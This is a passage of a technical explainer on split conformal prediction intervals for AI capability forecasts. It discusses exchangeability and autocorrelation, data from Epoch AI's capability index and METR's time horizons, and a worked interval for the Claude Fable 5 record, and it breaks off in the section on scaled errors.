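# Distribution-free prediction intervals for AI capability trends: when split conformal prediction survives autocorrelation

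## What a conformal interval promises and how split conformal builds one

Conformal prediction puts a range around a forecast so that the range contains the outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It makes no assumption about the shape of the forecast errors, and it works with any forecasting model, such as a straight line, a growth curve or a neural network. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form in 1998. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, a simpler version that needs less computation and that most people now use.

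Such a range would be useful for forecasts of AI capability, because most of them extend a trend. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes the usual method as picking an indicator, estimating how fast it is rising and solving for a date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a typical example. On its capability scale, the best AI models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line for three years adds 1.65 units and gives a score of around 4.4 by October 2028.

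An analyst planning with that 4.4 will also want a range that contains the actual value 90% of the time, preferably one that doesn't assume normally distributed errors, because twenty or thirty observations are too few to check the tails of the distribution.

### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain one future observation. A confidence interval for the slope of a trend describes how precisely the data determine the average rate of progress. It does not give a range for the forecast, because a future observation will miss the trend line even if we know the line perfectly.

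The two can differ a lot in size. Suppose 25 observations scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of 1 unit. In the middle of the data, the standard error of the line is 1/√25, or 0.2 units. The standard error for a new observation there is √(1 + 1/25), or about 1.02 units, which is about five times as large. With 2,500 observations, the first falls to 0.02 and the second stays close to 1.

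The textbook method then assumes that the errors are normally distributed and multiplies this standard error by the corresponding constant, roughly 1.64 for a 90% interval. If the real errors are mostly small with an occasional huge one, the constant is wrong, and the interval's coverage (the probability that it contains the outcome) is no longer 90%. Split conformal replaces both the standard error and the constant with a single number, the size of one past prediction error.

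### The procedure

Write α for the error rate the analyst will accept, so that 1 − α is the nominal coverage, and α = 0.1 for a 90% interval. In the notation of Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, the first n₀ observations serve for fitting and the next n₁ form the calibration set. The steps are:

1. Fit the forecaster to the first n₀ observations, then leave it alone.
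2. For each observation in the calibration set, compute the forecast and record the absolute error. This is the conformity score. (Despite the name, a high conformity score means a bad miss.)
3. Sort the n₁ scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n₁ + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. Forecast the new observation and report the forecast plus or minus q.

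In an invented example, the nine sorted calibration errors are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.7. For 90% coverage the rank is ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9, so q is 3.7 and a forecast of 150 becomes the interval from 146.3 to 153.7. For 80% coverage the rank is 8, so q is 2.4 and the interval runs from 147.6 to 152.4.

The calibration set can't be used to fit the forecaster, because a forecaster usually fits its training data too closely. Its errors on that data are smaller than its errors on new data will be, so an interval based on them is too narrow. An analyst also loses the guarantee by trying a straight line and a curve, keeping whichever has the smaller calibration errors, and then computing q from those same errors.

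A bad forecaster, on the other hand, does no harm to coverage. It produces large conformity scores, and so a wide interval.

### Why the interval covers

The proof is short enough that Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the result "almost obvious". ("Inductive" is an older name for split conformal.)

If the n₁ calibration scores and the new observation's score are all different, the interval contains the new outcome exactly when its score is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores are below the new score, or equivalently, when the new score's rank among all n₁ + 1 scores, counting from the smallest, is at most k.

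Now suppose the n₁ + 1 scores are exchangeable: they have the same joint distribution in every order. Then the new score is no likelier to be the largest than the smallest or the fourth, and each of the n₁ + 1 ranks has the same probability. Therefore

P(the interval contains the outcome) = k / (n₁ + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n₁ + 1)⌉ / (n₁ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only increase the coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that without ties, the rounding adds at most 1/(n₁ + 1) to the coverage, so the interval is not needlessly conservative.

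The rank includes the "+ 1" because the new score is ranked along with the calibration scores. With ten calibration scores and a 90% target, the formula gives ⌈0.9 × 11⌉ = 10. The new score falls at or below the tenth-smallest calibration score with probability 10/11, or 91%. Using the ninth would reduce coverage to 9/11, or 82%.

The argument requires only exchangeability. It holds for any error distribution, any forecaster and any series length. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the proof does not require independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but dependent. An ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely, yet every order of the same cards has the same probability.

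The scores depend on the fitting data as well as the calibration data, so the condition has to hold given the fitting data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough for the calibration observations and the new one to be exchangeable conditional on the fitting data. This can be hard to meet in a time series, because the first calibration observation comes right after the fitting data and may resemble them far more than the newest observation does.

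### The smallest usable calibration set

The rank k cannot exceed n₁, because there are only n₁ scores. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) handles this by adding an infinite value to the list in place of the unobserved score. If the required rank lands on that value, q is infinite and so is the interval, which has the promised coverage but is useless.

A finite interval therefore needs (1 − α)(n₁ + 1) ≤ n₁, which rearranges to n₁ ≥ (1 − α)/α. The minimum is 4 calibration scores for 80% coverage, 9 for 90%, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%. These minimums are the same for every forecaster, and they are restrictive when the full dataset has only a few dozen AI models.

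At the minimum size, q is the largest error in the calibration set, so one unusually large error sets the width of the whole interval. Small calibration sets also allow only a few coverage levels, which are multiples of 1/(n₁ + 1), and the procedure rounds up to the next one. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives these levels explicitly. With 18 scores and a 90% target, the rank is 18 and the coverage is 18/19, almost 95%. With one more score, the rank is still 18, so q drops from the largest error to the second largest, the coverage falls to exactly 90%, and the interval can narrow noticeably.

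### Coverage is an average over calibration sets

The probability in the proof is taken over both the new observation and the calibration set, so the 90% is an average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the realised coverage. An analyst has only one calibration set, and if it happens to contain nine easy cases, q is too small and the interval will miss too often until someone recalibrates.

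When the data are independent draws from one distribution and the errors are continuous, the interval's true coverage varies around that mean with a Beta(k, n₁ + 1 − k) distribution. Each score can be replaced by the fraction of the error distribution below it. These fractions are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true coverage is the k-th smallest of the n₁ fractions, which has that Beta distribution.

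With n₁ = 9 and a 90% target, k is 9 and the coverage follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution. The coverage is below x only if all nine fractions are below x, which has probability x⁹. Setting x⁹ = 0.1 gives x = 0.774. So even with ideal data and the recipe followed exactly, one interval in ten has coverage below about 77%. The chance that the coverage is below 90% is 0.9⁹, or 39%.

More calibration data help, but slowly, since the spread shrinks with the square root of n₁. The same formula gives these figures for a 90% target:

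| Calibration scores (n₁) | Rank used | Average coverage | Level that one interval in ten falls below | Chance that coverage is under 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 77% | 13% |
| 19 | 18 | 90% | 81% | 8% |
| 39 | 36 | 90% | 84% | 3% |
| 99 | 90 | 90% | 86% | 0.3% |

An analyst can ask for a stronger guarantee, with 90% confidence that this particular calibration set gives at least 90% coverage. Taking the largest score provides this guarantee once 0.9 to the power n₁ falls below 0.1, which first happens at n₁ = 22. With nine scores, no finite interval of this kind can provide it.

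Vovk also gives a quick bound that avoids the Beta distribution. With probability 1 − δ, the coverage falls short of the target by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₁)). This bound is too loose to be much use for short series. At n₁ = 9 and δ = 0.1, it allows a shortfall of 36 percentage points, while the exact calculation gives 13.

All these figures assume independent data. Exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that it doesn't force the calibration scores to settle around the true error distribution as their number grows. If they don't, the coverage from a single calibration set can be far from 90%, however large the set is. For a time series, the table is therefore best read as showing what happens under good conditions.

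### Autocorrelation, stationarity and mixing

A small invented series can illustrate most of the terms used to describe dependence in time series. Each value is the sum of the current and previous tosses of a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, so every value is 0, 1 or 2.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own values a fixed number of steps earlier. In the coin series, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a toss, and values two steps apart have zero correlation because they share none.

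A series is stationary if its joint distributions do not change when the series is shifted in time. The coin series is stationary because every block of five consecutive values has the same joint distribution, and the same holds for blocks of any other length. A running total of wins and losses at a fair game is not stationary, because its spread grows with every round. Many textbooks use a weaker definition, in which only the mean, variance and autocovariances stay constant, as *Strict Stationarity* explains. The results about conformal coverage use the strict definition.

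Mixing means that the past and the future become nearly independent once the gap between them is long enough. The β-mixing coefficient β(τ) measures the dependence that remains after a gap of τ observations. It is the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of the past and what comes after the gap, and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the coin series, skipping a single value removes all dependence, so β(1) = 0. If instead one toss decides whether the whole series is heads or tails, β(τ) is one half for every gap.

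That last series is exchangeable because reordering its identical values changes nothing. The coin series mixes almost at once but is not exchangeable. It can produce 2, 1, 0 in that order but never 2, 0, 1, because a 2 needs two heads, a 0 needs two tails, and neighbours share a toss. Mixing and exchangeability are therefore separate properties, and a time series whose dependence fades quickly can still fail the condition in the proof.

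### Trends and forecast errors

A trending series violates exchangeability much more severely. Its late values are higher than its early ones, so shuffling them would produce sequences that the real process would almost never generate. A frontier series, the sequence of AI models that set a new record when released, is the extreme case. Each entry beats the one before by definition, so only one order can occur.

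This makes the interval fail if the forecaster ignores the trend. Suppose a series runs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the forecaster always predicts 5.5, the average of the first ten values. The nine calibration values, 11 to 19, produce errors from 5.5 to 13.5, so the 90% interval is 5.5 plus or minus 13.5. Its upper end is 19, and the next value, 20, falls outside it. Adding calibration values doesn't help, because the next error is always the largest so far, so coverage is zero.

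But the proof requires only the scores to be exchangeable, not the raw series. A forecaster that follows the trend removes it from the errors. If the capability measure rises along a straight line with independent noise of constant spread, and the forecaster's line matches it, the errors are just the noise, which is exchangeable. Differencing, an older practice that models the changes from each period to the next instead of the levels, has the same purpose. *Stationarity and differencing* notes that most forecasting methods assume some transformation of this kind will make a series approximately stationary.

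Real errors only come close to that. If a line is too shallow by a tenth of a unit per step, its errors grow by that amount each step, as in the counting example but more slowly. Changes in measurement also cause problems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found that new benchmark versions did not always preserve the scale and that evaluation protocols changed over time, so errors from before and after such a change may not belong to one distribution.

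A forecaster that uses recent observations can produce errors that are not exchangeable even when the data are. If the data are independent and the forecast is the previous value, each observation appears in two successive errors, once as the outcome and once as the forecast, so neighbouring errors have a correlation of −0.5. For a forecaster that does not use recent observations and is fixed in advance on separate data, Barber and Pananjady show that, by their measure, the scores are never further from exchangeable than the data. They are often much closer, because a single error carries so little of the information in an observation.

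Some autocorrelation usually remains in the errors after all this. Barber and Pananjady simulated a mild version. They gave the forecaster the true regression function and made each error a moving sum of random shocks, much like the coin series. Over a million trials per setting, the 90% interval reached 90% coverage when the errors were independent and fell short whenever the sums overlapped. The shortfall appeared to be proportional to the length of the overlap and inversely proportional to the number of calibration points.

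## Choosing a capability series and stating what is forecast

Whether forecast errors are close to exchangeable depends a good deal on which series the analyst picks and which future value the interval has to contain. Forecasters mostly use four kinds of series: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons, accuracy on a single benchmark, and training compute. Points in the first two are estimates from a statistical model, so one mistake in that model can move many points at once.

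### How Epoch AI estimates the ECI

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each AI model m has a capability C(m), and each benchmark b has a difficulty D(b) and a slope s(b). The expected benchmark score is

score(m, b) = σ(s(b) × (C(m) − D(b))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far above that point every AI model scores close to 100%, and the benchmark no longer separates good ones from better ones. The paper fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by least squares, to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It left out AI models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

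The scores alone don't determine the scale, because predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The paper sets the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses a different scale. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without an uncertainty interval, so these two models evidently anchor it. They are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so the paper's trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

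Because the AI models share benchmarks, their capability estimates also share errors. If the fit puts a new benchmark's difficulty one point too high, every result on it implies a capability one point too high. According to the paper, the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models do well on them and most results therefore lie on the flat part of the curve. AI models released within a few months of each other tend to take the same new tests, so neighbouring points have similar errors, which adds autocorrelation unrelated to the pace of progress.

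A model's index also depends on which tests are included. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. An index based mostly on coding results would therefore overstate a Claude model's overall capability.

### How METR estimates time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models in units of human working time. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that it solves half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on tasks that take a human t minutes:

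ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).

The chance is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power a/b. With invented values a = 3 and b = 0.5, it is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The 80% horizon, where the right-hand side equals ln 4, is only about 9 minutes.

The horizon estimates all depend on the same task suite. It has 228 tasks in 79 families, usually with around four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate instead. A wrong time for one task affects the estimated horizon of every AI model that attempts it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

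On a log scale, a factor of 2.3 adds the same 1.2 doublings to every past and future horizon, so the forecast and the outcome shift together and the forecast error stays the same. The factor matters only if the question names an absolute length, such as whether some AI model will reach a one-week horizon by 2028.

An error that varies along the scale is a bigger problem. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced this linear relationship with a flexible rising curve shared by all 26 AI models they studied, then re-estimated the models' horizons. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from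 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The new curves predicted success on held-out task families better than METR's formula on all twelve measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the new curves comes from the pooled results.

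Because of the flat stretch, a small error in estimated ability produces a large error in the horizon near 5 minutes but not near 5 hours. The calibration errors used to build a conformal interval may therefore have different distributions in the GPT-4 period and in 2026. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability before converting it into minutes. After a linear rescaling, these abilities almost match the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). The published series may thus be a decent measure of ability with misleading units, and a forecaster who needs only a consistent scale can still use it.

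### Where the time horizon series stops

The original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged version 1.1 suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also warns readers not to treat its series as a complete list of the most capable AI models. It had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so a record in this series is the longest horizon only among the AI models METR had time to test.

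Updates resumed on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new plot includes tasks that are more open-ended or take humans far longer. The series therefore continues, but after a six-month gap and with a different set of tasks. Appending the November points to the May ones would assume that both sets of tasks measure capability on the same scale.

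The previous change of version suggests otherwise. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa's audit of public evidence up to 12 August 2026, compared seven AI models that METR had measured under both versions 1.0 and 1.1. On a log scale the slope between them was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling under the old version corresponded to a factor of 2.3 under the new one. On releasing version 1.1, METR (2026) noted that the new estimates generally fell inside the old confidence intervals, yet the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 to 89 days, a speed-up of about the same ratio as the slope. Seven models are few for estimating a slope, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change of scale would take about 31.

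### Benchmark accuracy and training compute

Accuracy on one benchmark needs no joint fit and anyone can check it, but the series is useful only for a short time because scores soon reach the maximum. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, the best AI model scored about 5% at the launch in July 2025. By September 2026, fourteen months later, the top score on a revised version was 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". A forecaster has little data for calibration early in such a series, and a straight line fitted to the later rise soon passes 100%.

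Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, has no upper limit, but it is an input and does not directly measure what the model can do. In 2024 Robi Rahman and David Owen of Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable AI models doubles roughly every six months, or quadruples each year.

Costa's audit has compute estimates for 43 of 62 selected AI models. These include all 35 open-weight models but only 8 of the 27 closed ones, and none of the closed models from 2026. The data are therefore sparser at the frontier, where most people want the forecast. Errors on disclosed models give no guarantee for undisclosed ones, because developers do not choose at random what to disclose.

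The series are also hard to combine. Only seven of the 62 have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, too few to fit a relationship and then calibrate an interval. Of the audit's 71 substantive quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's version 1.1 programme. These results all use one set of tasks, so they are not independent replications, and the evidence is less varied than it looks. Costa picked the sample, so these shares describe only that sample, not AI models in general.

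| Series | Length | Spacing | Usual scale | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, reasoning frontier | 13 records, September 2024 to June 2026 | 16 to 104 days | Points, roughly linear in time | Shared benchmark difficulties |
| METR time horizon | 26 AI models up to May 2026 | Irregular, with a gap until November 2026 | Log of minutes | Shared tasks, unreliable above 16 hours |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 14 months from 5% to 97.6% | Depends on releases | Percent or logit | Saturation |
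| Training compute | 43 estimates among Costa's 62 AI models | Depends on disclosure | Log of operations | Missing closed AI models |

The ECI makes the best running example of the four. It had not hit a ceiling by September 2026, Epoch AI publishes all the values in one table, and a straight line fits its recent frontier fairly well. The series is still very short, with thirteen records.

### Records and irregular releases

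The September table lists roughly 230 AI models. Epoch AI counts 23 of them as records and divides these into two series. The first has ten models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The second runs from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 and has thirteen "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The split reflects a change of trend in 2024, from 6 points a year to 14. When one company releases two record-breaking models on the same day, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, only the better one is included in the series.

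A frontier series is a running maximum, so an AI model can set a record partly because measurement error raised its score. If two equally capable AI models have indices with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher index will be 1.1 points too high on average. A standard deviation of 2 points is about right, since the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76. The true bias is probably smaller, because part of the error is common to all AI models and cancels when we compare them. But the margins between records are also small. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by 0.77 points, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29.

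A lucky record is also harder to beat, so it tends to delay the next one. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 on 9 June 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59. Their intervals overlap almost entirely with Claude Fable 5's, so we can't tell which of the three is ahead. But the frontier series keeps the highest estimate, so it stayed at 162.48 through 1 September, while Epoch AI's trend line rose above 165.

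The reasoning records are also unevenly spaced, with twelve gaps that range from 16 to 104 days and average 53. At 14 points a year, the trend rises 0.6 points during the shortest gap and 4.0 during the longest. A forecaster that numbers the records 1, 2, 3 and ignores their dates will have this difference in its errors. Fitting against release date fixes that problem, but the errors are still unevenly spaced in time, so the correlation between neighbouring errors combines pairs about two weeks apart with pairs more than three months apart. The mixing coefficients in the coverage theory are defined by lag in observations, and here a lag of one observation has no fixed length in time.

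### When past values change

When Epoch AI refits the ECI, a new benchmark result can change that benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the ECI scores of AI models released years ago. METR's past horizon estimates also change. In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that it had corrected a mistake in its regularisation (a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme). The correction lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and had less effect on earlier ones. An equal percentage drop in every horizon would have left the errors on a log scale unchanged, but because recent horizons fell more, the trend became shallower.

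"The ECI of the next record" can therefore mean the first value that Epoch AI publishes or the value in its table a year later. The analyst should choose one and calibrate on errors of the same kind. Calibrating on first-published values requires archived copies of the table. Using one snapshot is easier, and the running example does this with the data of 1 September 2026. But benchmark results from after each release have already refined the older values in a snapshot, so the calibration errors may be smaller than those a forecaster would have made at the time.

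### Log and logit scales

The size of a conformity score depends on the scale on which the analyst measures the forecast error. Suppose three successive forecasts of the time horizon are 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours, and the outcomes are 45 minutes, 3 hours and 12 hours. In minutes, the errors are 15, 60 and 240, and they will probably keep growing, as in the counting example. In doublings, all three errors are log₂(1.5), or 0.58.

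A series that grows exponentially is best forecast on a log scale. If q is one doubling and the forecast is 16 hours, the interval runs from 8 to 32 hours. Converting the endpoints back to hours doesn't change the coverage. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the outcome lies inside the interval on one scale exactly when it lies inside on the other.

Accuracy needs a transformation that keeps prediction intervals between 0% and 100%. The logit of accuracy p, ln(p/(1 − p)), does this by stretching the scale near both ends. A miss of two percentage points is 0.08 on the logit scale if the forecast was 50% and the outcome 52%, but 0.71 if the forecast was 96% and the outcome 98%. An interval of plus or minus 1 logit runs from 27% to 73% around a forecast of 50%, and from 87% to 98% around a forecast of 95%.

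The noise still varies with accuracy after a logit transformation. On a benchmark with 50 independent questions, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for an AI model with a true accuracy of 50%, and about 3 points at 95%. On the logit scale these become roughly 0.28 and 0.65, so the noise grows rather than shrinks as accuracy nears 100%, and a perfect score has an infinite logit.

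In Costa's audit, the slope between scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro depended on the scale. For six AI models with results on both, it was 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 on a log scale. MMLU-Pro therefore looks like a shifted version of MMLU on the logit scale and a stretched version on the other two. The analyst has to choose the scale, as well as the forecaster, using the fitting data, before looking at the calibration errors.

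The ECI needs no further transformation. Its S-shaped curve already accounts for each benchmark's floor and ceiling, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability estimates rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85).

### Three possible targets

An analyst can forecast the next frontier release, the frontier on a given date, or any new AI model. People confuse the first two partly because the same trend line can be used to forecast both.

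Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next frontier release, as a function of its release date. For 11 June 2026, two days after Claude Fable 5, the interval ran from 158.98 to 167.00. But a new record had to beat 162.48, so more than two fifths of that range was impossible. A conformal interval of the form "forecast plus or minus q" has the same defect. The analyst can fix it by raising the lower end to the standing record, which loses no coverage unless a refit lowers that record in the meantime.

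The frontier has a value on every date, whether or not anyone releases anything. Epoch AI's interval for 17 September 2026 begins at 162.49, just above the standing record. If no new record arrived by that day, the frontier would lie outside the interval, but the interval would not have failed, because it was made for a release that had not happened. Forecasting the frontier on a date requires errors measured at dates, including dates in stretches with no progress. Sampling the frontier every day doesn't add useful errors, since its value is the same on all 84 days after 9 June.

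Forecasting the score of any new AI model brings in far more data but makes the question vaguer. The table lists 20 more releases between Claude Fable 5 and mid-August, with scores from 145.19 (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) to 161.59 (Claude Opus 5). Their median is about 155, eight or nine points below the frontier trend. A 90% interval for this target has to be wide enough to cover small, cheap models, so readers learn little from it about the frontier. The extra observations are also less independent than their number suggests, because companies release related models together, as OpenAI did with the three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

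With so few records, the next frontier release is the easiest target to calibrate, because each past record supplies one outcome and one error, and consecutive forecasts do not have to cover overlapping periods. The release date is unknown, so the interval has to be conditional on it. In the running example, the target is the ECI of the next AI model to exceed 162.48, given its release date and using the scale of the 1 September 2026 table.

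## Building the interval on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The September table has no record after Claude Fable 5 yet, so the worked example uses Claude Fable 5, the thirteenth reasoning record, as the outcome to predict. Suppose an analyst has the first twelve reasoning records and wants an interval for the thirteenth, knowing only that it comes out on 9 June 2026.

The separate trend for reasoning models comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the data up to successive dates and measured how well each predicted later releases. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several accelerating curves also did well.

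### Six records to fit and six to calibrate

The analyst counts days from 12 September 2024 and fits a least-squares line to the first six records:

forecast = 137.623 + 0.038462 × day.

The slope is 14.0 points a year. The analyst then keeps the line fixed and compares its forecasts with the next six records. The ECI values below are Epoch AI's, and the error is the actual value minus the forecast.

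| AI model | Release date | Day | ECI | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 0 | 136.64 | used to fit | |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.67 | used to fit | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | 144.63 | used to fit | |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 216 | 147.06 | used to fit | |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 271 | 147.51 | used to fit | |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 329 | 150.00 | used to fit | |
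| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 390 | 150.29 | 152.62 | −2.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 432 | 153.06 | 154.24 | −1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 455 | 155.07 | 155.12 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 511 | 156.22 | 157.28 | −1.06 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 539 | 158.55 | 158.35 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 588 | 161.71 | 160.24 | +1.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 635 | 162.48 | 162.05 | +0.43 |

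The six absolute calibration errors, from smallest to largest, are 0.05, 0.20, 1.06, 1.18, 1.47 and 2.33. For 80% coverage, q is the error at rank ⌈0.8 × 7⌉ = 6, which is 2.33. The interval is therefore 162.05 ± 2.33, or 159.71 to 164.38. Claude Fable 5's score of 162.48 is well inside it.

If the errors are exchangeable, the interval's coverage averages 6/7, or 86%, over possible calibration sets, because the rank of 5.6 had to be rounded up to 6. If the errors are also independent, the Beta calculation shows that one in ten intervals built from six scores has coverage below 68%.

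For 90% coverage the rank is ⌈0.9 × 7⌉ = 7, and there are only six scores. The interval is infinite.

Raising the lower end of the 80% interval to the standing record, GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71, leaves 161.71 to 164.38.

Epoch AI published its comparison of curves in April 2026, after eleven of the thirteen records had come out. An analyst who picks a straight line because of that report lets up to five calibration outcomes influence the choice of forecaster, and the guarantee doesn't account for that. Someone working in August 2025, with six records and no such report, might have chosen a curve.

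### Moving the split

Using nine of the twelve records for calibration gives enough scores for a finite 90% interval but leaves only three records to fit the line. The fit to o1-mini, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slope of 14.5 points a year and forecasts 162.58 for Claude Fable 5. Its largest calibration error is 2.58, again for GPT-5 Pro, so the 90% interval runs from 160.01 to 165.16. The 80% interval uses the second-largest error, 1.47, and runs from 161.11 to 164.06.

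Both intervals contain the outcome, and the 80% interval is narrower than the one from the even split. But this result depends on three data points that happened to lie close to the later trend. Raising o1-mini's score by one point lowers the June 2026 forecast by 2.3 points when the trend is fitted to three data points, and by 1.0 when it is fitted to six.

The ECI's own uncertainty about o1-mini is larger than that, with a 90% interval that extends down to 132.97. If o1-mini had scored 132.97 and nothing else had changed, the three-point line would have risen by 21 points a year and predicted 171.06 for Claude Fable 5. The largest calibration error would have been 7.68, giving a 90% interval from 163.38 to 178.75, which misses the actual score of 162.48. The six-point line would have given an interval from 162.05 to 169.38 at the 80% setting, which only just includes that score.

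With the wrong slope the errors grow over time, as in the counting example, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Moving the split the other way, to eight records for fitting and four for calibration, doesn't help either. Coverage of 80% is still attainable, but GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which both fell below the earlier line, pull the slope down to 12.6 points a year. All four calibration errors are then positive, and the last is 3.24. The forecast is 160.10, and the interval runs from 156.86 to 163.34. Although the line is fitted to more data, its forecast is off by 2.38 points instead of 0.43.

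### Signed errors

The absolute error is the same for a record two points above the line as for one two points below it. The analyst can instead keep the sign and use the most negative and most positive errors as separate lower and upper margins. The calibration errors run from −2.33 to +1.47, which gives an interval from 159.71 to 163.52.

The signed-error interval is narrower but has less coverage. The new error falls outside it if it is below all six calibration errors or above them all. These are two of the seven equally likely ranks, so the coverage is 5/7, or 71%. A finite 80% interval needs nine calibration scores with signed errors and four with absolute errors, and a finite 90% interval needs 19 and nine.

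Signed errors are more useful for a one-sided limit. A planner who worries only about faster progress than expected can use 163.52 as an upper limit with 86% coverage, since only one of the seven ranks lies above it. The absolute-error interval has the same coverage but a higher upper end, 164.38.

Taking absolute values discards the information in the signs. The first four calibration errors are negative and the last two are positive, so the records started below the line and ended above it.

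### Scaled errors

The interval of plus or minus 2.33 has the same width for a release next week and a release next year. A common remedy is to divide each error by a number that reflects how hard the forecast was, take q from the scaled errors, and multiply q by the corresponding number for the new forecast.

For a straight line, a natural choice is the factor from the textbook prediction interval,

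h(day) = √(1 + 1/6 + (day − 185.3)² / 71,463),

where 185.3 is the average day of the six fitted records and 71,463 is the sum of their squared distances from it. The factor grows as the forecast moves away from the fitted data. It is 1.32 for GPT-5 Pro, 1.85 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 2.00 for Claude Fable 5.

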